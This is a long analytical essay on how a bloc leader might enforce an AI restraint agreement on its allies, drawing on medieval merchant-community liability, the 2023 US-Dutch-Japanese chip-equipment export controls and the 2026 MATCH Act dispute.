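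Shared liability gave even a biased court a reason to side with a foreign lender. Suppose a merchant owes 50 abroad, and his town's merchants together earn 500 a year in the lender's town. If his town's court protects him, he keeps the 50 but his neighbours may lose the 500. A court that cared only about its own people would therefore make him pay to avoid that loss, and its reason would be stronger the more trade was at stake. According to *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange*, communities came to care about their collective reputation, which led their courts to act even though they were partial.

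The medieval system combines the two halves of the earlier game, a court that polices its own members and the threat of retaliation against everybody. In the simple game, it wasn't clear why an offender's neighbours would bother to fine him for hurting a stranger. Under the medieval system, they fined him because retaliation would have put their own goods at risk.

Community responsibility gave courts a motive to treat outsiders fairly, but they could still make mistakes because they didn't always have the same facts. If a merchant said he had paid and the lender said he hadn't, each town's court might honestly believe its own man. The debtor's court would then refuse to compensate the lender, the lender's court would conclude that the other town was protecting a thief, and innocent merchants from the debtor's town could lose their goods.

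Greif dates a shift towards individual legal responsibility to the late thirteenth century. In his account, which P2P Foundation's *Birth of Impersonal Exchange* quotes, the system made trade between strangers possible. This encouraged the growth of trade and new institutions, which helped wider systems of law eventually replace the system.

The communities' own growth would have strained the system. If each merchant abroad has a 1% chance per year of a disputed debt that his court fails to settle, the town's yearly risk of retaliation rises from 18% with 20 merchants abroad to 87% with 200. An honest trader would more and more often be held responsible for the debts of people he had never met. Courts in large towns would also know less about each merchant, and foreigners would find it harder to check whether a man belonged to the town he named.

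In *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, Masten and Prüfer (2014) model how communities and courts support cooperation in different kinds of transaction, and find that the existence of courts weakens enforcement by communities. The model is consistent with the rise of the medieval law merchant, the commercial law that traders applied among themselves, and its later replacement by state courts. They explain this shift by the costs and risks of long-distance trade. In a hybrid AI agreement, where leaders police their allies and a joint commission handles what they miss, the commission might similarly give leaders less reason to police. The leaders' and the commission's clearing rates therefore couldn't simply be added together.

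Greif's wider work has drawn sharp criticism. He argued that the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants active around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century, enforced honesty through a closed coalition that relied on reputation. The economists Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie reject this, arguing that the Maghribis used formal legal mechanisms and did business with outsiders, and that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. In his reply, *The Maghribi traders*, Greif says that he had always noted the traders' use of courts, but he disputes the stronger claim that they combined reputation and law much as European merchants did.

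Even if Edwards and Ogilvie are right about the Maghribis, their argument doesn't refute Greif's account of the European towns, because community responsibility was a different institution that relied on courts from the start. Their argument is still a reason to be cautious about how neatly he fits historical evidence to a model, and about treating the towns as proof that collective liability works.

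Governments with similar formal rules can also distribute power differently. Genoa and Pisa were both governed by a *podestà*, a magistrate with executive power. In Genoa the office balanced rival factions, while in Pisa it reflected one group's dominance over another. Similarly, a treaty clause making Washington or Beijing responsible for its allies would leave open whether the allies accepted its discipline or put up with it only as long as they had to.

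### From merchants to allied states

The towns came close to doing all four of a bloc leader's jobs. Their courts judged what merchants owed, investigated complaints, made offenders pay and answered to the foreign town. Because the towns did this for the benefit of outsiders, they are a better precedent than export controls for a bargain between rivals.

States need group responsibility for a different reason than the people in the game and the medieval market, who held the whole group responsible because they couldn't tell one outsider from another. China can tell the Netherlands from Japan, but it may lack access to a Dutch data centre or enough leverage over the Dutch government. Where it has both, it could hold the Netherlands responsible directly, without involving the United States.

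The offence is also harder to repair. A court could compensate a lender by collecting the money owed, but no payment can erase a laboratory's knowledge of how it trained a forbidden model. For some breaches, a leader could offer rough compensation. If an ally had used more than its share of computing power, Washington might cut its own use by the same amount until the bloc had made up the excess. Beijing could check this cut without relying on an American explanation, and the prospect of making it would give Washington a reason to watch its allies.

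The largest difference is how much punishing a member hurts the group. A town with hundreds of merchants lost little by fining one of them. An ally may supply a machine that the leader's chip makers can't buy elsewhere, or host bases that the leader needs, so disciplining it could hurt the leader badly. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 if the pause holds and 1.0 if it collapses. A leader certain that Beijing would otherwise end the agreement should therefore accept a loss of up to 1.5 to make an ally comply. If it saw only a 40% chance of that response, it should accept no more than 0.6. Disciplining an indispensable ally could cause a larger loss than either figure, and the ally would know this when deciding whether to comply. The superpowers had the same difficulty when they tried to stop important allies from building nuclear weapons.

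Expulsion, the threat that backed the fine in the game, would also work badly in an alliance. A merchant who was expelled lost his business, and the town no longer had to worry about him. But an expelled ally, like a suspended state, would no longer be bound by the limit, and Beijing would have nobody to hold responsible for the ally's conduct.

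## How the Netherlands and Japan came into line with US chip-tool controls in 2023

In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of machines for making advanced chips, less than a year after the United States had restricted its own. The United States needed their cooperation because Dutch and Japanese firms made machines that no American company could supply. It has no power over either country comparable to a medieval town's power to make its merchants pay.

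### The machines and the few firms that make them

A chip factory builds circuits on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, one layer at a time. A deposition tool lays down a thin film. A lithography machine then shines light through a patterned plate, called a photomask, to print the circuit's outline on a light-sensitive coating. An etching tool removes the material the pattern leaves exposed. The factory repeats this cycle many times and needs every kind of tool, so a country that can't buy one of them can't make the chip.

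Lithography limits how small the features of a chip can be. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The next best use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre. Immersion DUV machines have a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print finer features than dry machines, which have only air there.

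In 2019, Dutch and Japanese firms had more than 99% of the world market for lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. American companies dominated several kinds of deposition, etching and inspection equipment. Besides the Dutch company ASML, the leading firms are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan, according to the South China Morning Post. Another Japanese company, Nikon, competes with ASML in immersion lithography.

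With so few suppliers, three governments could control most of the trade, but none could do it alone for long. If American firms left the Chinese market, Dutch and Japanese firms might develop replacements for the American tools, which is known as backfilling. Previously, they had little reason to spend billions competing with established American products, but a Chinese market without American sellers could have given them one. CSIS estimates that China would probably have needed decades to replace the American equipment by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

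### From Washington's rules to the allied ones

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department issued rules meant to stop Chinese-owned factories from making advanced chips. The department listed 11 types of equipment that are useful only for such chips and required a licence to sell them to anyone in China. It would normally refuse the licence if the buyer was a Chinese company, but would decide case by case if the buyer was, say, a South Korean company with a factory in China.

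For most other tools, sellers needed a licence only if the factory made logic chips at 16 nm or below, short-term memory at 18 nm or below, or storage memory with 128 layers or more. The nanometre figures are labels for generations of technology. American companies could still sell ordinary tools to the 28 nm factories of SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, but not to its 14 nm ones.

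The United States acted before its allies partly because Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could. According to CSIS, it also wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself.

The Dutch government was publicly reluctant. In November, the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that the Netherlands would not copy the American measures "one-to-one" (The Japan Times, 2022). She also said that the United States could not simply impose such changes, because "the Americans need us too", according to the export-control journal WorldECR (2022). When a Dutch newspaper reported in December that the government had agreed to restrictions, two members of parliament asked whether the report was true. The government declined to discuss confidential talks and said that it had no change of policy to report (*Vragen van de leden Hammelburg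 en Sjoerdsma*, 2022).

In late January 2023, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an agreement, though some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because details remained open. The governments published no text, but people with knowledge of the talks told CSIS that the terms restricted exports of advanced lithography equipment to China and prevented backfilling. At the end of February, Japan's trade ministry had still announced nothing officially, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2023).

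On 8 March, Schreinemacher told parliament about the coming Dutch controls. Japan announced its own on 31 March, and they took effect in July. The Netherlands published its regulation on 30 June and applied it from 1 September, nearly 11 months after the American rules.

Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) cites a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data showing that China imported $5 billion worth of chip-making equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of the imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

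### What each government controlled

The Dutch regulation, published in the government gazette (Staatscourant) as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), covers a short list of items: the better immersion lithography machines, three kinds of deposition equipment, the protective films for EUV photomasks, and the equipment for making those films. Exporters also need a licence for specially designed parts, and for software and technical knowledge related to the listed equipment.

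The line for lithography depends on two numbers. One is the smallest feature that a machine can print, which the exporter calculates as

resolution = *K* × wavelength / numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects and *K* is a constant, 0.25 in the Dutch regulation. A machine with a 193 nm light source can need a licence only if the result is 45 nm or less. The best immersion lenses have a numerical aperture of about 1.35, which gives 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. A good dry machine has a numerical aperture of about 0.93, which gives 52 nm, so it needs no licence.

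The control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-member export-control regime, has the same 45 nm limit but uses a *K* of 0.35. This gives the immersion machine a value of 50 nm, which is above the limit, so the machine is not controlled. The Dutch government could control immersion machines by lowering *K* alone, without mentioning immersion or China.

The Dutch control also covered only machines that could line up a new pattern with an earlier one to within 1.5 nm. Less precise immersion machines could therefore still go to China without a Dutch licence until the government extended the requirement to them in September 2024.

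Japan's list is longer because Japanese firms make a wider range of tools. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* describes 23 types of equipment, including tools for deposition, etching, heat treatment, cleaning, photomask inspection and lithography. The table compares the three systems as they stood in 2023, and the American column shows the October 2022 rules.

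| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed equipment | 11 types for advanced chips | Better immersion lithography, three kinds of deposition, EUV mask films and tools to make them | 23 types across most steps of chip-making |
| Destinations | China | Everywhere outside the EU | Everywhere, with easier licences for some countries |
| Unlisted tools for an advanced chip factory | Licence needed | No equivalent | No equivalent |
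| Blacklist of named companies | Broad | None | Narrow, mainly for links to weapons of mass destruction |
| Citizens who help advanced Chinese factories | Licence needed | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Servicing | Limits on parts, expertise and advice | Licences for special parts and know-how for listed machines | Licences for controlled technology leaving Japan, but not for engineers living abroad |
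| Sales to Chinese-owned advanced factories | Normally refused | Case by case | Case by case |
| Main legal basis | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 |

The allies thus matched Washington's controls on many of the most important machines, but not most of the rules around them. For example, an American company couldn't sell SMIC an older, unlisted tool for its 14 nm factory, because the factory made advanced chips. A Dutch company wouldn't have needed a Dutch licence to sell such a tool, because Dutch controls on the use of unlisted goods mostly concern weapons and surveillance. Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, listed such gaps before the Senate in February 2023 and concluded that Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell China goods and services that their American competitors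 could not.

Neither ally named China. When a member of parliament asked why, Schreinemacher replied that Dutch policy was country-neutral and that the destination was one of several factors the government weighed in each application (Eppink and Schreinemacher, *Vragen van het lid Eppink*, 2023). Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, likewise said that his government did not have "one particular country in mind". However, Van der Putten writes in *ASML, China, and Dutch national security interests* (2023) that the Dutch restrictions were widely understood to be aimed mainly at ASML's business with Chinese customers.

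Despite the neutral wording, Japan allows companies to use a general licence for exports to countries such as the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan but requires a more restrictive licence for China. CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* describes this difference and also explains how a controlled Japanese machine could legally reach China indirectly. If the ministry licensed the machine's export to a second country, Japanese law did not control its resale from there to a third. The ministry could ask the exporter to promise to report any resale, but it couldn't punish the exporter for breaking that promise.

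The rules on servicing matter because lithography machines need expert help to work. Schreinemacher told parliament that Dutch staff would always be involved in setting up and starting the machines, and that this work required export licences. The Netherlands could therefore keep some influence over a listed machine after its sale. But the country did not generally ban its citizens from helping Chinese factories. Under the American rules, American engineers needed a licence to support advanced chip-making in China even if all the equipment was foreign.

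Legal powers explain some of the differences. The Netherlands would have preferred to add the equipment to the Wassenaar list, but that requires the agreement of every member, including Russia. So Schreinemacher relied on an article of EU law that lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. This allowed a broader justification than the article on weapons of mass destruction, which CSIS had expected her to use. CSIS suggested that American officials kept stressing China's nuclear and missile programmes partly to remind the Dutch that they could use the weapons article.

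But both allies could have acted earlier under the powers they eventually used, and could have adopted a policy of refusing most sales to China. Allen and Goldston conclude that gaps in legal authority cannot fully explain the allies' reluctance, and leave open whether poor American diplomacy or weak political will was to blame.

### How the Foreign Direct Product Rule works

The United States could also control some allied exports without the allies' consent. Its Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) extends US licensing beyond goods leaving the United States to certain goods made abroad with US technology.

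For example, a Japanese company might use American software to design a machine, build it in Japan and sell it to a factory in China. If the machine, buyer or intended use falls within one of the rule's categories, the company needs a licence from the US Commerce Department, even though the machine has never been in the United States. The rule can also apply to goods made with such equipment. If a factory in Taiwan makes chips using equipment that is a direct product of American technology, certain sales of those chips would need a US licence. Taiwan had publicly promised to support enforcement of the rule before the Dutch and Japanese reached an agreement with Washington.

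No ally has a meaningful equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule (FDPR), and this limits what allies' controls can achieve. In 2019, Japan tightened exports of several chip-making chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies responded by moving production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. This was legal because Japan's controls covered only goods leaving Japan. A Japanese FDPR could have also covered the chemicals that the companies made abroad.

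Washington could have used the FDPR to require licences for ASML's machines if the Dutch government did not. Dutch ministers would have known this, and a government facing that prospect might well prefer to write the rule itself and keep the licensing decisions. But there is little public evidence that American officials threatened to do so in the talks of 2022 and 2023. Neither CSIS nor Allen and Goldston report such a threat, and Schreinemacher publicly denied that the United States could simply impose its controls.

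Washington made the threat more explicit in December 2024, when it applied an expanded foreign direct product rule to South Korean equipment but left room for an exemption if South Korea adopted equivalent controls. This shows how the rule can put pressure on an ally, but it doesn't prove that the same pressure produced the January 2023 understanding with the Netherlands and Japan.

### Why the two governments agreed

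The Dutch government gave national security as its reason for the controls. Schreinemacher's letter of 8 March (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, 2023) lists three goals: to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as weapons, to avoid unwanted strategic dependence in the long term and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. According to the regulation, advanced chips can make a crucial contribution to some military systems, so the government needs to know in advance who will use the equipment and for what.

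These goals were older than the American rules. According to an earlier letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2022), the cabinet adopted the framework on 18 December 2020, almost two years before the United States acted. So the Dutch did not invent their security argument in 2023 to please an ally.

But American influence also predated 2023. In 2019, the Trump administration reportedly used classified intelligence to persuade Dutch leaders to limit exports of EUV machines. In October 2020, the Dutch defence ministry concluded in an internal memo that continued exports would make it more likely that a NATO member would one day face advanced weapons. The same memo described the United States as the country's most important security partner and noted that it had emphatically urged the Dutch not to sell EUV technology to China.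 After several years of such contacts, nobody outside the Dutch government can cleanly separate its own judgment from Washington's.

Japan's government also said that it was not aligning itself with the US measures of October and that its own package was different. It justified the controls as necessary to maintain international peace and security. In 2021, its trade ministry had said that Japan should be "strategically essential and strategically independent" in the US-China technological contest. Export controls could serve that aim by protecting what only Japan could supply, but Japan's independence was harder to demonstrate because it adopted them so soon after the United States did.

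American and European analysts put more weight on American pressure. CSIS describes the October rules as a diplomatic gamble that succeeded in January. *The future of export controls on quantum technologies* (2024), from the Dutch think tank Clingendael, says the US government pushed its two allies to follow because it was dissatisfied with the stalemate in the Wassenaar Arrangement. These accounts are compatible with the allies' own, because a government can believe that a control is justified and still need a push before it accepts the cost.

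Part of that cost was the risk of losing sales to foreign rivals. If only one of the three countries had restricted a tool that all of them could make, its firms would have lost Chinese customers to firms in the other two. In her December 2022 letter, Schreinemacher mentioned talks with Washington about unintended effects on the level playing field among chip-equipment firms. The October rules had already reduced the risk for the allies, because American companies could no longer supply the same customers. In lithography, the Netherlands and Japan mainly risked losing sales to each other, so it was useful to act together.

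The narrow Dutch list also kept the expected cost down. The Dutch government said it had chosen the items as "surgically" as possible. On the day of the March letter, ASML told investors in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it did not expect a material effect on its business. Nishimura similarly expected only a limited effect on Japanese companies' earnings. It's therefore uncertain how the allies would have responded if Washington had asked for controls that threatened their leading firms.

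Secrecy probably helped too, because both countries feared Chinese retaliation. Trade between the Netherlands and China was worth €73 billion in 2021. The allies published no agreement and named no target, which gave Beijing less to react to. CSIS argues that the White House would have liked a public signing ceremony but took its allies' wish for secrecy seriously. Consultation may have mattered for the same reason, since a minister who insists that her country makes its own assessment must be seen to have some freedom to make it.

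### How much of a leader's work Washington did

Washington had the largest say in the aim and timing of the controls, while its allies kept control of the details and of individual licensing decisions. In 2021, a US national commission on AI had recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan align their licensing so that all three would normally refuse to sell China EUV and immersion lithography equipment. In 2023, the Dutch and Japanese governments restricted exports of many of the machines on the commission's list. But they didn't adopt a policy of normally refusing licences, and the Dutch exempted the less precise immersion machines.

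Monitoring of exports stayed mostly national. A Dutch exporter applies through customs, naming the buyer, final user and destination. The trade minister then decides. Schreinemacher told parliament that the government would judge each application nationally and on its merits. The regulation gives the United States no role in that decision, although American intelligence may still find out about a sale.

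The job was also unusually easy. The Dutch government expected 24 licence applications at the start and about 20 a year after that. It pointed out that users can't simply move such large and complex machines, because the new site would have to meet demanding technical requirements. A secret training run would be much harder to follow, because a laboratory can copy software to another site in seconds.

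Even if Washington could see that a machine had gone to a Chinese factory, it couldn't tell from the shipment alone why the Dutch minister had approved it. The Dutch rule allowed case-by-case approval, so she might have had good evidence that the factory made older chips, or she might have given in to commercial pressure. A flat ban would have made breaches easier to recognize, but the allies might not have accepted one.

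The case provides less evidence about correcting breaches, since the public record of 2023 contains no clear example of Washington catching an ally in one and making it stop. The Dutch minister could have responded to a complaint by withdrawing a licence for reasons of foreign and security policy. Washington could share intelligence, press her to act or threaten to use the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), but enforcement in the Netherlands would still have depended on a Dutch decision.

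The alignment was also slow for an AI agreement. The Dutch controls took effect about seven months after the January understanding, longer than the 5.7 months that a country cheating two years into Gan's pause would need to overtake its rival. A bloc leader would therefore need its allies to pass the necessary laws before the agreement began. Stopping a single breach could then take much less time than writing the first rules did.

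Those laws might be harder to obtain than the controls of 2023, which the Dutch and Japanese governments could impose using existing powers over exports of goods and technology. An AI restraint agreement would also limit what a laboratory does at home, such as how much computing power it uses for one model. Export licensing powers would not cover a training run that stays inside the country, so governments might have to ask their parliaments for new authority over domestic companies.

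The allies had promised China nothing, and no one answered to it on their behalf. Beijing took its objections to each government separately. It requested consultations with the United States at the World Trade Organization. China's foreign minister urged his Japanese counterpart not to "help a villain do evil", and its ambassador in The Hague warned that China "won't just swallow this". Schreinemacher's April letter, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023), confirmed that the Netherlands was discussing the measures with China and would continue to explain its reasons and clear up uncertainties.

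The case therefore suggests only that the United States can align allies it depends on when they already share its concern, when it accepts similar costs first and when it lets them adopt weaker versions of its rules. It had to persuade only two governments, and a few firms made nearly all the restricted equipment. A larger bloc would probably include allies with less at stake in security and more to lose commercially.

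The case can't show that Washington would restrain the same allies for China's benefit. Some methods that worked in 2023 would be harmful in a bargain with China. An unpublished understanding made retaliation less likely, but Beijing could not judge compliance with limits it had never seen. Case-by-case licensing gave the allies useful freedom, but a similar exception for a Dutch training run could look to Beijing like Washington shielding an ally. In an AI agreement, the United States and its allies would have to settle on terms that China could read and explain every exception to China.

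## The dispute since 2024 over making allies match US controls

The Netherlands and Japan kept the controls they had adopted in 2023, and the Dutch government tightened its own in 2024. But neither country copied the rest of the American rules, though many people in Washington had hoped they would. By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing a law that would set them a deadline, and the Dutch government was trying to stop it.

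### Tighter Dutch licensing and an American exemption

At the start of 2024, ASML disclosed that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence to ship two of the company's better immersion machines, which affected a few Chinese customers. The Biden administration had reportedly asked for some shipments to stop. The licence had made the shipments legal, so the Dutch government was reversing its own lawful decision, apparently at the request of the United States.

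The next change concerned less precise immersion machines, which the Dutch rules of 2023 had not covered. In October 2023, the United States claimed the power to license such machines if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced Chinese factory. The claim did not apply if the exporting country controlled the machines itself. In September 2024, the Dutch government extended its licence requirement to these machines, and ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington. The government cited security, but the change also gave it back a decision that Washington had taken over.

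In December 2024, the United States extended its licensing requirements to chip-making tools from many other countries, including South Korea, but exempted tools exported from the Netherlands and Japan. The exemption rewarded both governments for having their own controls, and it gave Washington leverage over them because Washington could later withdraw it.

### What Chinese factories could still buy and have repaired

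The licence requirement did not ban sales, and Chinese factories kept buying deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These factories accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. One estimate in the article puts the number of DUV machines in Chinese factories at 340 or more, over twice the total about three years earlier. SMIC uses some of them to make AI processors for Huawei, though only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%.

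China's share of ASML's business has since fallen. It was 29.1% of total sales in 2025, and the company expects about 20% in 2026, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). Other published figures for 2025 range from 27% to nearly a third. The figures may differ partly because some count only equipment sales, which exclude servicing, the source of about a quarter of ASML's revenue.

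Servicing is the other gap that American critics want to close. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate tools and replace parts. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the Dutch and Japanese governments let their companies service equipment in Chinese factories even if they would no longer allow its sale. US controls bar Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from doing the same work in Chinese factories that make advanced chips.

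The governments never published their January 2023 understanding, so outsiders can't tell whether this servicing departs from it. The bill's sponsors call the servicing a loophole. Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML* reports that Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten considers the bill unnecessary given existing rules and agreements. Both sides may be sincere, since the leader can see a repair visit as cheating while the ally sees it as compliance. Better monitoring won't settle the dispute if they disagree about the rule rather than about what the engineers did.

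### What the MATCH Act would require

Members of both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, or MATCH Act, in the House and Senate in April 2026. The House version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) applies to every "allied supplier country", meaning any country that makes the relevant equipment and is not a "country of concern", such as China or Russia. A country can therefore be included without having agreed to join.

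These countries would have to adopt two kinds of control. One is a China-wide ban on equipment that Chinese companies can't yet make in volume and to a comparable standard. The ban would include every immersion DUV machine, however precisely it aligns its patterns, so it would override the test that let less precise machines leave the Netherlands freely in 2023. Factories in China that foreign companies already owned would be exempt.

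The other control covers almost anything sold to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, or to any factory that belongs or has ever belonged to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. It also covers Chinese makers of chip-making equipment. The bill's opening findings name 15 companies in all.

Allies would also have to refuse licences for servicing at these factories. The bill defines servicing to include repairs, installation, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. An engineer in Veldhoven, where ASML is based, would therefore need a licence to advise a Chinese customer by phone.

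American officials would begin negotiating as soon as the bill became law. After 150 days, they would have to certify that every supplier country had matched the controls or give Congress a list of those that had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply. Otherwise they would have to impose American controls on equipment from the listed countries, either through a version of the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) or by restricting the use of essential American components.

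The bill would give them jurisdiction over foreign products that contain any controlled American content or chips presumed to have been made with American technology. Nearly all modern machines contain chips, so an ally's companies would find it hard to avoid the law by replacing American parts.

This sanction is well designed in one respect. The export restrictions would fall on the countries that had not complied, and Washington could lift them for any country that later did. If that country then weakened its controls, Washington would have to reimpose the restrictions within 60 days. Sugaya and Wolitzky's results support penalising individuals in this way rather than the whole group.

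### How Congress changed the bill

A committee version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), softened several terms within three weeks. In June the bill's House sponsor offered another version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to the annual defence bill.

| | Introduced, 2 April | Committee version, 20 April | Defence bill amendment, 16 June |
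|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Sales to the listed factories | Refuse | Normally refuse | Normally refuse |
| Servicing at those factories | Refuse | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Chinese companies named in the findings | 15 | None | None |
| Duty to consult allies about what to control | No | No | Yes |
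| Officials may keep certifications confidential | No provision | No provision | Yes |

The 240-day deadline is more realistic than the 150-day one, since the Dutch needed about seven months to put the January 2023 understanding into effect. Confidential certifications might also help an ally that feared Chinese retaliation, as the unpublished 2023 understanding did.

Other additions made the bill stricter. In the committee version, an ally could lose its relief from American controls if it weakened its own controls "through licensing administration policies or practices". This addresses a weakness in the 2023 arrangement, where a government could keep a strict rule but approve most license applications. American officials would also write to the heads of foreign equipment makers to explain the new controls and the penalties, so Washington would be disciplining the companies directly as well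 as asking their governments to do it.

Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites people familiar with the talks who said that by 3 December 2026 all the congressional leaders whose approval was needed had agreed to include the MATCH Act in the final defence authorization bill for fiscal year 2027. Congress had not yet released or voted on the final text. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the MATCH Act seemed likely to become law.

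Eastland also reports that companies would no longer be banned outright from servicing restricted tools but would need American permission. Some press accounts in November still gave the deadline as 150 days, while the Hindustan Times gives eight months, which fits the committee's 240 days. If the president signed a bill with that deadline in late December, the allies would have until about August 2027.

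### Would closing the gap slow China down?

The MATCH Act's sponsors defend it on grounds of both security and fairness. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Senator Pete Ricketts complains that American restrictions are stronger than those of close allies, which "puts American companies last". In the same release, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says that chip-making equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China and Japan's second largest. If an American firm gives up a sale and a Japanese competitor makes it instead, the United States is no more secure.

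*MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, makes the security case at more length. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a country that controls only chips has to keep catching smugglers. Controls on chipmaking machines restrict China's production for much longer. On this view, servicing matters because China would struggle to keep its lithography machines running without foreign help. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk expect the machines to stop working within a year without that help.

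ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop, because many of the engineers who service these tools are Chinese and live in China. If ASML and Tokyo Electron left, Chinese factories could hire the engineers, probably at higher pay. Parts would be harder to replace than staff. A DUV machine uses up its laser, and nobody yet knows whether the current suppliers could still deliver lasers to China, though a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply substitutes.

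ASML's main argument is that the restrictions would speed up Chinese competition, as its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026. The broker Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chip-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Controls tightened over the same years, which fits Dassen's argument, but Beijing was also subsidising its toolmakers and had wanted self-sufficiency long before. CNAS adds that selling and servicing foreign machines teaches Chinese engineers how the machines work.

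The effect of a ban probably differs by type of tool. Chinese companies are already close to the frontier in etching and deposition, so banning sales of those tools could give them customers they are ready to serve. In lithography, domestic production meets only about 1% of China's needs, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis critical of the bill. A ban on new lithography machines would therefore hurt China more, though it would also limit the supply of ordinary chips for cars and electronics. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips with such machines.

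The allies can't be sure which side is right, and that uncertainty matters for an alliance. In 2023, ASML expected no material effect from the Dutch controls. In October 2026, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales at risk from the bill at up to $9 billion. The Netherlands would be risking those sales for a security benefit that even specialists dispute.

### Why the Dutch government objected

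Dutch ministers lobbied against the bill for months. In June 2026 they were in Washington to discuss it for the second time in a short period, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, came away irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). As a member of parliament in 2022, Sjoerdsma was one of two people who asked whether reports of a deal with Washington were true.

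The Dutch government's public objection is about who decides on export controls. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 18 November that the government considered such reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners. In a fuller statement, included in Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026), the foreign ministry said that each country is responsible for its own national security policy, and therefore for its own export controls.

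On 26 November, Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China, according to Quell (2026), *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*. Dutch members of parliament wrote to Congress calling the bill coercive, according to Handelsblatt's *Chipkonzern*, and the cabinet sent its own letter. Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in Paris on 2 December and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December. The Dutch government has also indicated that it would try to prevent the law's implementation if it passed, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *美限制ASML銷陸 荷總理批：不明智*.

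The dispute spread to the European Union. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November that he shared the aim of preventing misuse of advanced technology and that European controls had "no leakage". But he said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The French trade minister said that all EU instruments remained available in response. Three years after its 2023 negotiations with one small country, Washington faced a possible joint European response.

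An earlier Dutch concession doesn't cleanly show how much of this resistance comes from the use of a statute and how much from the cost. In September 2024, the Dutch gave way to an American claim over their machines by extending their own licensing, and the American claim lapsed. The MATCH Act invites them to do roughly the same again. But the 2024 change concerned a few models, left the Dutch government free to approve sales, and came with no public deadline. The new demands are larger and more rigid as well as more public, so both possible causes changed at once.

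A statute probably does make it harder for an ally to agree to match US controls. Schreinemacher tightened controls after private talks and presented the decision as her own, while a minister who tightens them five months into a countdown set by a foreign legislature will look as if she has given in. But a statute makes the threat more believable, because a president can't quietly drop it to please an ally or win a concession from Beijing. ChinaTalk calls the resulting controls almost immutable, though the House versions would expire after five years.

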